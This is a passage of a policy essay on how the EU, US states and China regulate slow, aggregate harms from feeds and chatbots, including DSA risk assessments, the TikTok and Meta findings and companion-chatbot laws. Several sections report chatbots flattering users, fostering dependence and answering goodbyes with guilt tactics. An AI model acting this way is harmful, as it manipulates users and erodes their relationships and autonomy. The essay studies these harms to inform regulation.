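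Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. These can include changing the design of the service or testing and adapting its algorithms, but the company must take account of freedom of expression and other rights. Under Article 37, it must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises. The auditors' verdict is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is either of the last two, the company has a month to set out what it will do, or to explain why it won't follow the auditors' recommendations.

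Article 40 gives regulators access to the data they need and lets them require platforms to explain how their algorithms work. Independent researchers can also request data for studies of systemic risk once a national regulator has vetted them. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes to a request, for example to protect trade secrets.

If the Commission decides that a company has broken these rules, it must order the company to comply, and it does not need to show fault to do so. It can also fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but only if the company acted intentionally or negligently.

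### Harm without an identified victim

No user could win a claim over the hypothetical chatbot that causes 23,000 extra cases of depression. But under Article 34, the company has to assess those cases as a negative effect on public health, and nobody needs to identify a patient. The duty also covers foreseeable effects, so the company can't wait for cases to appear before assessing the risk.

The Commission also does not have to find an unlawful video or a reply that a reviewer would reject, because the duty concerns the design of the whole service. This avoids the no-difference argument, since nobody has to determine what any single output contributed.

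A company can break Article 34 just by failing to look for systemic risks. Lange argued that chatbot providers have an ethical duty to investigate slow harms. The Act places a similar legal duty on designated services, though the Commission enforces it rather than the user.

The Commission still needs evidence that a risk exists and that the safeguards are inadequate. That evidence can come from trials, surveys and internal data about users in general. The Act is much less useful for rare disasters. If Allan Brooks had been the only person to lose three weeks to a false formula, his case wouldn't have been a systemic risk, however bad ChatGPT's responses had been.

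### Three preliminary findings

The Commission made three preliminary findings in 2026 about harm from patterns of use. In a preliminary finding, the Commission tells a company what it thinks is wrong and what should change, and the company can inspect the evidence and reply. None of the three had led to a final decision by late November 2026.

The details of the first two come from European Commission press releases, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) and *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). The fullest account of the third is Martin's *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (2026).

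| | TikTok, 6 February | Instagram and Facebook, 10 July | TikTok, 6 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design at issue | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications, personalised recommendations | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications, personalised recommendations | A feed that recommends more of whatever a user watches or likes |
| What the company allegedly failed to assess | How long minors use the app at night; how often people open it | How long minors use the apps at night; whether optimising reels and stories leads to compulsive use | How the feed leads people into long runs of similar videos |
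| Safeguards that allegedly don't work | Time limits that users easily dismiss; parental controls that take time and skill | Time limits that users easily dismiss; parental controls that take time and skill; tips on a separate safety page | Mixing other subjects into the feed; refreshing it; a "not interested" button |
| Changes the Commission wants | Disable infinite scroll over time; effective breaks, including at night; a changed recommender system | Autoplay and infinite scroll off by default; effective breaks; recommendations less geared to engagement | Recommendations based on what users say they want, not on how long they watch |

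*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the February findings "a categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform". Meta's case opened in May 2024, and PPC Land's *Meta faces 6% turnover fine* (2026) describes it as now entering the defence phase. Meta's American settlement in August doesn't restrict infinite scroll, which the Commission wants turned off by default.

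A company can easily take the indicators in the first two findings from its own logs. They don't prove harm, because a teenager may be awake at two in the morning for other reasons. But late-night use is a better warning sign than total hours, since it probably replaces sleep. A careful company could examine the figures and conclude that few of its users are in trouble, but the Commission complains that TikTok and Meta disregarded the indicators.

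The Commission is less convincing on how the harm arises. In its press releases, it says that a constant supply of new videos puts the brain into "autopilot mode" and that research links this to compulsive behaviour, but it doesn't name the research. By March, it hadn't published the findings themselves, according to Lievens, Shala and Verdoodt in Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether the evidence came from trials or from surveys showing that unhappy people scroll more.

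### When the repetition is the problem

The November finding is the closest any regulator has come to acting against an aggregate harm. Officials told reporters that they had deliberately examined videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as those in the "what I eat in a day" trend. One such video can appear harmless, and removing it would make no noticeable difference, but the officials argued that hundreds or thousands of them damage mental well-being, especially in young or vulnerable people.

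If someone keeps watching videos about weight loss, TikTok's feed shows them more, because the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest", in the Commission's words, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). But someone with an eating disorder may watch every such video while wishing they would stop appearing. The Commission therefore wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want. This respects users' choices better than a ban on sad videos would, since a widow may find videos about grief comforting, though it won't help someone who is ill enough to ask for diet videos.

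Many people made these videos, and none of them decided that a 15-year-old should see 300 in a row. TikTok's system put the series together, so TikTok is the natural party to hold responsible. A chatbot provider has an even weaker case for blaming others, because its model also writes every item in the series.

The Commission obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. It understandably keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, but this prevents outsiders from checking whether the tests separated the algorithm's influence from users' own choices, as Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues did with automated accounts on YouTube. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) describes Amnesty International research in which a child's account went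 from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones in under an hour. This shows what the feed can do to an account that engages with such videos, but not how many children's feeds develop that way.

TikTok told the news service MLex that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives its users direct control over what they see. One of the main disputes is whether that control works. The Commission says refreshing the feed helps only briefly and the "not interested" button stops working after a while.

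### TikTok's own risk assessment

TikTok had already described the problem in its published risk assessment for 2025, which Isola (2026) examines in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* TikTok accepts that repeated viewing of what it calls "Concentrated Content" can harm well-being even when every video follows the rules. It then puts this risk in a broad category with extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rates the category as a whole as medium-high in severity and "likely" in probability, with a medium risk remaining after its safeguards.

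One rating for so many risks can't show how serious any of them is. If TikTok had greatly reduced dangerous challenges but done nothing about rabbit holes, the category's rating might still have dropped from medium-high to medium. The assessment also gives little information about what the feed recommends after someone watches a first sad video, or how quickly the videos become more extreme.

A worse flaw is that TikTok supports the lower rating with figures for videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Its main safeguard, which it calls dispersion, is meant to stop the feed from showing too many similar videos that are individually acceptable. As Isola points out, the removal figures don't show how often people still receive one permitted video after another on the same theme. TikTok was reviewing individual outputs to judge a risk that, by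 its own account, arises from acceptable ones. It also judged its user tools by how many people adopted them, without showing that they helped.

For adults, TikTok also attributes the risks to "the way some Adult Users use the Platform". The YouTube experiments showed that users' choices matter, but Article 34 requires platforms to assess how their design influences the risk, and a statement about users doesn't do that.

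TikTok apparently had a way to get better evidence. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review, according to which TikTok kept about 10% of its users in a control group that didn't receive changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His case can't show whether the changes would have saved him, but comparing the control group with other users (a holdback experiment) could have shown whether the changes reduced harm.

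This experiment is much harder to defend than the holdback of a chatbot's memory described earlier. Withholding memory delays a feature that might be harmful, but TikTok withheld a protection it already had reason to think some people needed. A company testing a safeguard this way should at least exclude users who show signs of being at risk and stop the test as soon as the benefit is clear.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

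On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first chatbot in the Act's strictest tier. OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged 159.1 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March. That is about a third more than the 120.4 million it had disclosed by October 2025, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). The duties start around the turn of the year, and OpenAI's first risk assessment is due at the same time. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the deadline as the end of December.

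It is unclear how much of ChatGPT that assessment must cover. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can search the web but often answers without doing so. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation doesn't appear to separate the two functions. They compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messaging. By analogy, OpenAI could argue that the assessment need only cover search. The user figure behind the designation also covers only search. If only search counts, the assessment could leave out a conversation about loneliness in which ChatGPT never searches the web.

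The best argument for including the chat function is the wording of Article 34, which covers a service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system. That case looks fairly strong when the risk is users becoming dependent on the assistant. A user sees one product with one personality, and can move from asking for a clinic's opening hours to confiding in the assistant within the same conversation. If the assistant uses details from a search in a later chat, assessing search alone would separate connected interactions, which is how aggregate harms escape notice.

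A narrow reading would also leave out most of what has gone wrong, including Brooks's weeks of discussion. Neither the Commission nor a court has settled the question.

Even a broad reading would leave gaps. In Nora's case, Birch, the small companion app, has far fewer than 45 million users. If it neither searches the web nor lets users share content publicly, it probably wouldn't qualify even with more users. The provider of Birch's underlying model could be designated for its own assistant and still have no obligations under these articles for the conversations on Birch. Under the recitals, however, designated services should cooperate where they share a risk, which would help people who use several large assistants.

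### What an assessment of dependence on ChatGPT would need

If the chat function is included, OpenAI would have to assess how many people dependence might affect and how badly. It estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of heightened attachment. Applied to the 159.1 million people who use its search function in the EU, that rate would give about 240,000 people. The figure is very rough, and attachment isn't the same as dependence.

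The assessment would also have to cover small effects on every user. If ChatGPT made each user lonelier by 0.10 standard deviations, the effect that Zhao and colleagues measured, the share of very lonely people would rise from 5.0% to 6.1% on the earlier assumptions. That is about 1.75 million more people out of 159.1 million. The calculation assumes that one short trial applies to every user in Europe, which is unlikely, so OpenAI could reasonably reject the result. But it would need a reason to do so, because the recitals require companies to use the best available information and scientific insights.

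An ordinary claimant wouldn't win a case in Texas over an effect this small. The effect could still be a serious systemic risk under the Digital Services Act, because under the Act's recitals companies should consider whether an effect could reach many people and whether it would be hard to reverse.

The table contrasts an assessment with the weaknesses of TikTok's and one that would be much more useful.

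| Part of the assessment | Weak version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | One rating for "emotional well-being" | Separate ratings for use that people can't reduce, lost contact with friends, and lost sleep |
| Indicators | Total minutes and satisfaction scores | Night use, how often people open the app, failed attempts to cut down, and survey answers about friends |
| Cause | "The habits of some users" | The effects of flattery, memory, voice and notifications, each compared with a version without it |
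| Groups | An average over all users | Results for minors and vulnerable adults, and for different languages and countries |
| Safeguards | The number of people who turned on break reminders | The change in dependence among people randomly given reminders |
| New features | Assessed in the next yearly report | Assessed before release if they could have a critical impact |

Article 34 requires platforms to consider regional and linguistic differences. A model trained not to flatter people in English may still flatter them in Polish or Portuguese. Most of the experiments on flattery took place in the United States, so the French trial of daily personal conversations with AI is especially relevant as evidence from inside the EU.

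The company must also say how its advertising system and use of data affect the risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that, shortly before the designation, OpenAI announced plans to sell advertising in ChatGPT across Europe. Advertising might give the company a reason to prolong conversations, so the assessment should check whether conversations become longer or replies more flattering where adverts appear.

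OpenAI has enough users to run the large holdback experiment described earlier, since each group of 3.1 million would be only about 2% of ChatGPT's search users in the EU. The Act requires safeguards to be effective. It doesn't expressly require such an experiment, but a company that never measures the effect will struggle to show that its safeguards work.

Researchers could check some of this work. Article 40 gives them access to a service's publicly visible data, but this data reveals little about private conversations. To study dependence, vetted researchers would have to request non-public data, such as survey results or monthly counts of night use. They can request it only for research on systemic risks, so their access may depend on the outcome of the dispute about the chat function.

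### A risk that the Act doesn't define

Julian Morgan argues in *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the findings against Meta are legally shaky. An authority may punish a company only if the rule was clear enough for the company to know in advance what it had to do. The Act doesn't define "systemic risk" or addictive design, and it doesn't mention infinite scroll or autoplay. In a 2025 judgment concerning Amazon, the EU's General Court treated systemic risk as large-scale risk to society, but declined to adopt the measurable criteria that bank regulators use. Morgan thinks the Commission should have issued guidelines on particular risks, as Article 35 allows, before demanding specific changes.

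The vagueness is a practical problem as well as a legal one. AlgorithmWatch collected more than 30 real cases for an exercise described in *Researching Systemic Risks under the DSA* (2024) and sent them to outside experts, marking seven as a "grey area". The experts had to argue both for and against treating the cases they chose as evidence of a systemic risk. A company writing its assessment has to make the same judgment without knowing whether harm to 240,000 people is enough.

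Morgan's objection is stronger against the proposed remedies than against the duty to assess. A company that reads the recital on behavioural addictions should expect the Commission to want it to look at night-time use. It is much less clear that the Act requires autoplay to be off by default. Lievens, Shala and Verdoodt point to guidelines from July 2025, which recommend turning autoplay off by default for minors and say that minors shouldn't encounter endless scrolling. Those guidelines interpret a different article, Article 28, and only encourage platforms to extend the measures to adults. They would give OpenAI little help in deciding when a model agrees with a user too much.

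### Companies that mark their own work

The Commission relies heavily on companies' descriptions of their own risks. Dittmer argues that this puts regulators at a disadvantage, because they have to prove that an assessment is inadequate without having set a clear standard for an adequate one. She wants binding standards that companies must prove they meet.

The problem is evident in the first yearly report on systemic risks from the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators. The report drew on companies' assessments, audits and transparency reports, and on independent research, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies "massive risks" on online platforms* reports that the Board found massive risks but considered the platforms' management of them generally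 effective. In February 2026, after also examining internal data, the Commission reached a much less favourable conclusion about TikTok. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), which reviews the Board's report against the first two rounds of assessments, argues that the Board must examine companies' assessments critically and use work by academics and civil society.

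Independent audits are supposed to correct for self-assessment. The Act bans fees that depend on the result, and an auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the year before the audit. But the company pays the auditor and can keep the same one for ten years, which gives the auditor a reason not to upset the company.

An auditor may also check only the procedure, not its results. Article 34 requires a diligent assessment, so an auditor could confirm that the company consulted experts, rated every risk and kept its documents without finding out whether teenagers were losing sleep. Article 35 should prevent this, because it requires safeguards to be effective, and nobody can tell whether they are without measuring their effect. TikTok and Meta both had to undergo yearly audits before the 2026 findings. Either the auditors missed the problems the Commission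 describes, or the companies didn't fix them, or the Commission is mistaken.

### Slow decisions and no cheque for the user

Morgan notes that the Commission took about seventeen months to get from preliminary findings to a decision in its case against X. At that pace, it would decide on TikTok's addictive design in July 2027, on Instagram and Facebook in December 2027, and on TikTok's rabbit holes in April 2028. The TikTok proceedings opened on 19 February 2024, according to IT-Online, so the last decision would come more than four years later. Appeals could add years, and a feed can change many times in that period.

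The Commission can order temporary measures when users face an urgent risk of serious damage. It can also accept binding promises from a company and close the case. Morgan regards this outcome as the real purpose of the preliminary findings. A negotiated redesign could protect people sooner than a contested fine, but, as with Meta's American settlement, it might produce no ruling on whether the old design was unlawful.

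The possible fines are large. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, and a fine of 6% of that would be about $11 billion. So far the Commission has issued about €870 million in fines under the Act, by Hajdari's count. It fined AliExpress and Temu over illegal or unsafe goods, and X over content moderation and transparency. None of these fines was for harm that builds up through acceptable content.

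A fine wouldn't compensate anyone the service had harmed. Someone like K.G.M. would still have to bring her own claim and prove that the design contributed to the harm. The Act might help her indirectly, because companies must keep the documents behind each risk assessment for at least three years. Under the EU's new product liability rules, a court could order a company to disclose the relevant ones. But if the harm took five years to develop, the company may already have discarded the earliest documents.

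## Laws and product limits that act on patterns of use

The strictest duties in the Digital Services Act apply only to very large services, and each company chooses its own safeguards. Other laws and proposed laws also apply to smaller chatbot companies and have more specific requirements. These rules cover how long people chat, what a chatbot remembers and how attached its users become, so an official can often apply them without finding an unacceptable reply.

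### Manipulation under the EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act (2024) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably weaken someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A parallel ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Recital 29 includes harms "accumulated over time" and doesn't require the company to have intended them.

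This wording fits aggregate harm well, but an authority still has to identify a manipulative technique. A companion character that pleads with users not to leave is a fairly clear example. Sycophancy is harder to fit because it can emerge from training on users' ratings without anyone choosing it to manipulate them. A provider that measured the sycophancy and kept it because it increased use would have a weaker defence. Roeingh (2026) notes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the Act's drafters didn't have relationships with chatbots in mind.

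The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for providers of the most capable models to meet their separate duties under the Act. It lists harmful manipulation among the risks they must assess, and mentions influence across many turns of conversation. But the manipulation it describes is distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. That description fits covert political persuasion, which Velez and colleagues tested, better than it fits a user who slowly stops seeing friends.

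### Reminders in New York and California

New York's law covers a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about feelings and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. Under the New York Senate's bill S3008C, the operator must tell users they aren't communicating with a human at the start of a conversation, though once a day is enough, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

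California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Its three-hour reminders include advice to take a break, but only for users the operator knows are minors. That condition excludes many children. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a French survey in which 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, while their parents' answers put the figure at 26%. If some parents don't know their children use these tools, operators may not know that these users are minors.

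An earlier version of the bill went much further. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. It would also have required reminders for every user. The legislature removed the rule on rewards and encouragement, which dealt most directly with how a habit forms, and kept the timed reminders, but not for every user.

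Unlike New York, California lets injured users sue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. But users must show that the operator's violation caused their injury, so someone who never received a required reminder would have to argue that it would have prevented or lessened the injury.

### China's ban on inducing dependence

China's measures on human-like interactive services took effect on 15 July 2026. Singer and Sheehan (2026) say the draft moves well beyond China's early focus on controlling content. The law firm City-Yuwa has translated the full text into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

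Article 8 prohibits pandering to users so excessively that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. This comes close to legally defining dependence as an aggregate harm caused by sycophancy. Article 10 bars companies from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact or create dependence. Under Article 18, a company that notices signs of excessive dependence must remind the user that the replies come from an AI. It must also remind every user about the time after each two hours of continuous use. Article 19 requires an easy exit and forbids the service from prolonging the conversation when a user asks to leave.

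The measures give special protections to minors and older people. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for other humanlike AI services. A 35-year-old man who is becoming manic receives only the general protections. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), the legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin criticise the measures for using only age to decide who is vulnerable, and propose adding mental condition.

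China's fines are small. The maximum is 200,000 yuan, which Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) converts to about $30,000, equal to two days of New York's maximum penalty. The power to shut down a service is a much stronger threat.

| Rule in force | What triggers it | Main duty about patterns | Who enforces it | Applies since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
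| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation or exploitation likely to cause significant harm | Don't sell or use such a system | Mainly national authorities | February 2025 |
| New York | A chatbot that simulates a lasting relationship | Notice every three hours that it isn't human | Attorney general | November 2025 |
| California | A companion chatbot and a known minor | Reminder every three hours to take a break | Injured users | January 2026 |
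| China | Continuing emotional interaction | Don't induce dependence; reminder every two hours | Internet regulator and other agencies | July 2026 |

### Two European proposals

On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would cover companion and general chatbots that minors can use. Roeingh explains that Article 14 would forbid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot could not reuse what a minor had told it in earlier conversations unless safety required it. Roeingh gives the example of a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises to always be there. Each reply may look harmless, but months of such replies may draw the child away from other people.

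The proposal would require providers to assess the risks before release and keep monitoring them afterwards, but it exempts micro and small businesses from the monitoring. Many companion apps are small, and dependence mostly appears after release. Roeingh also notes that Article 14 doesn't expressly cover training, where much of a model's agreeableness comes from.

The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November, would protect adults too. These two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to include "addictive design" in their binding provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). The Act would add an off switch for addictive features (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (Eastmoney, 2026), a Chinese report on a draft leaked shortly before publication, lists autoplay, streaks and notifications unrelated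 to the user's own activity. The draft would also have let users turn off AI features that simulate a relationship to keep them talking.

The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). A design that manipulates someone into staying for another hour could therefore be unfair even if they buy nothing. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread infringements, and the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions.

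### What reminders and limits achieve

Allan Brooks, at about 14 hours a day, could have received four of the three-hour reminders daily. He already knew that ChatGPT was not human, so New York's version of the reminder would not have corrected his mistake, which was about a formula. Nora had 1,000 exchanges in a year, fewer than three a day on average, and would never have seen a reminder. Neither would most people in the French trial, who were asked for only one personal conversation a day. Rules based on continuous use miss increased loneliness, the harm for which the trials provide the best evidence.

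No published trial appears to have tested whether break reminders reduce dependence on chatbots. The nearest figure comes from social media, where TikTok's screen-time prompts reduced teenagers' average use from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, according to internal documents that NPR reported in 2024.

Limits that people set for themselves work better. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American smartphone users and gave some of them a tool for setting their own daily limits. The tool reduced their use of social media and other tempting apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. The participants had volunteered for a study of phone use, so the tool might do less for people who don't want to cut down.

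Compulsory limits have worked less well than one might expect. In 2019 China restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online games on most days. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 7 billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy play became less common afterwards. Their data didn't show players' ages, so adults' play could have masked a fall among minors, but children can also evade the limit by borrowing a parent's account. With a chatbot limit, users can also switch to another chatbot. Meta's two-hour limit for teenagers covers only two of its apps and is too recent to judge.

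A time limit also needs evidence to support where it is set. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* cites research in which each extra daily hour of social media was associated with a 13% higher risk of depression in adolescents. If the hours caused the increase and the effect compounded, cutting daily use from four hours to two would reduce the risk by about 22%. But unhappy teenagers may spend more time on social media, and Zhao and colleagues found that how many minutes people usually spent with AI made no difference to how much they benefited from giving it up.

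There is better evidence for requiring companion apps to let users leave easily. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in 2025 that popular companion apps answered more than a third of goodbyes with tactics such as guilt or a hint that the user was missing something. In their experiments, these replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. A reviewer could catch many of them individually, so they are partly an ordinary content problem. But banning them would also reduce use without capping anyone's hours.

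### Memory, flattery and referral

Restricting a companion chatbot's memory should make it feel less like someone who knows the user, and could also reduce flattery. Shomik Jain and colleagues (2025) gave models memory profiles drawn from two weeks of real use and found that several agreed with users more often. But no published trial has tested whether turning memory off makes people less dependent. The chatbot in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues remembered nothing between sessions, and its flattery still made users less satisfied with their friends, so a memory ban would not have prevented that harm.

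Forgetting is also dangerous, because a chatbot with no memory may treat a child's question about painkillers as routine even if the child mentioned suicidal thoughts the day before. The safety exception in the KIDS Act addresses this, though it means the provider must keep the most sensitive information. OpenAI's short-lived safety summaries are one way to keep it without storing everything.

Making replies less flattering has the best evidence of any change described here, because Ibrahim and colleagues tested less flattering replies directly against sycophantic ones. None of the rules described here limits flattery, although China's comes close. A provider that made the change could lose users who like being flattered.

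Referring users to other people is the hardest change to judge. From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, as Bass, Berry & Sims explain. That count will include referrals that users ignored, so it won't measure how many people called or were helped. China goes further by requiring the company to contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life is clearly at risk, which may help in an emergency but could discourage people from confiding. A crisis line is the wrong referral for ordinary loneliness. The Canadian trial in which students texted a stranger suggests that an introduction to another person would help more.

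### What providers test before release

OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. OpenAI wants the model to support the user's relationships with other people instead of encouraging exclusive attachment to the chatbot. On a difficult set of conversations, an automated judge found that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version.

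That is a large improvement in replies, but OpenAI did not publish evidence of a corresponding change in users' lives. The test would detect a chatbot telling someone it is the only friend they need, but not the loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found among people who mostly used ChatGPT for productivity.

### Fixed limits or a duty to prevent dependence

Fixed rules are easy to enforce. An inspector can open an app, talk to it for three hours and see whether the reminder appears. A small company knows what to do, and nobody has to prove that a particular user was harmed. But a company can comply fully while its users grow more dependent.

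A duty not to create dependence targets the harm itself, whatever its source, but regulators have to decide what dependence is and how much is too much. China's measures show how such a duty can be weakened in practice. The required safety assessment covers hours of use, users' ages, complaints and emergency procedures, but none of the listed items measures dependence or damaged relationships. The KIDS Act would require providers to judge what is "likely" to create dependence, and Roeingh doubts that anyone can say clearly where attachment ends and dependence begins.

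Measuring these effects is easier than companies may claim. China requires an assessment once a service has 100,000 monthly users. Suppose a service that size gave a randomly chosen half of its users a less flattering version, and one in twenty users in each group answered a survey. With 2,500 answers per group, the company could detect an average effect of about 0.08 standard deviations, which is smaller than the effect on loneliness in the trial by Zhao and colleagues. However, it couldn't detect a serious harm confined to 2% of users.

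Regulators should set fixed rules where these inconvenience users little, such as requiring an easy exit and banning guilt-inducing goodbyes, and should require companies above some size to measure outcomes. They could keep reminders as a minimum, but shouldn't accept them as proof that a company has dealt with dependence.

### The objection from autonomy

Adults may reasonably resent a government that decides how long they can talk to a chatbot. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, disputes the category of addictive design. It argues that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder, that no clinical evidence shows such design features cause addiction, and that a definition based on "excessive" use could cover books and television.

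ITIF is right that "excessive" is vague. But a law can protect people from losing sleep or friends without requiring a diagnosis, and a novel's next chapter doesn't change when a reader is about to put the book down. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, answer the objection by arguing that manipulative and addictive designs themselves undermine autonomy. Allcott and colleagues give this some empirical support. They estimate that 31% of social media use might be caused by self-control problems and that people would prefer to avoid this use. By the same estimate, most use isn't of that kind, so a strict cap would also take away hours that people want.

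Countries answer the objection differently. In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), Xin Yanyan of Fudan University argues that American law leaves artificial intimacy to users' own choices and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China's draft treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their wider relationships. The EU's proposed off switch falls between the two. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects that users would still have to turn the features off themselves. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) calls for features that reward time or spending to be off by default. That seems the better rule for adults, because anyone who wants autoplay or an affectionate companion can turn it on, and people who never think about the setting get the safer version. Quinn's self-torturer would also benefit from a limit he could set in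 advance and not easily undo the same evening.

Even with defaults, people who are better off with a chatbot still lose something, and they may include older people living alone. China's measures encourage companionship services for older people while banning dependence. Sudden changes can also hurt users. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a friend, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. A provider that makes a companion less warm should make the change gradually and tell users beforehand. China already requires advance notice when a service closes, but an update can remove a character while the app stays open.
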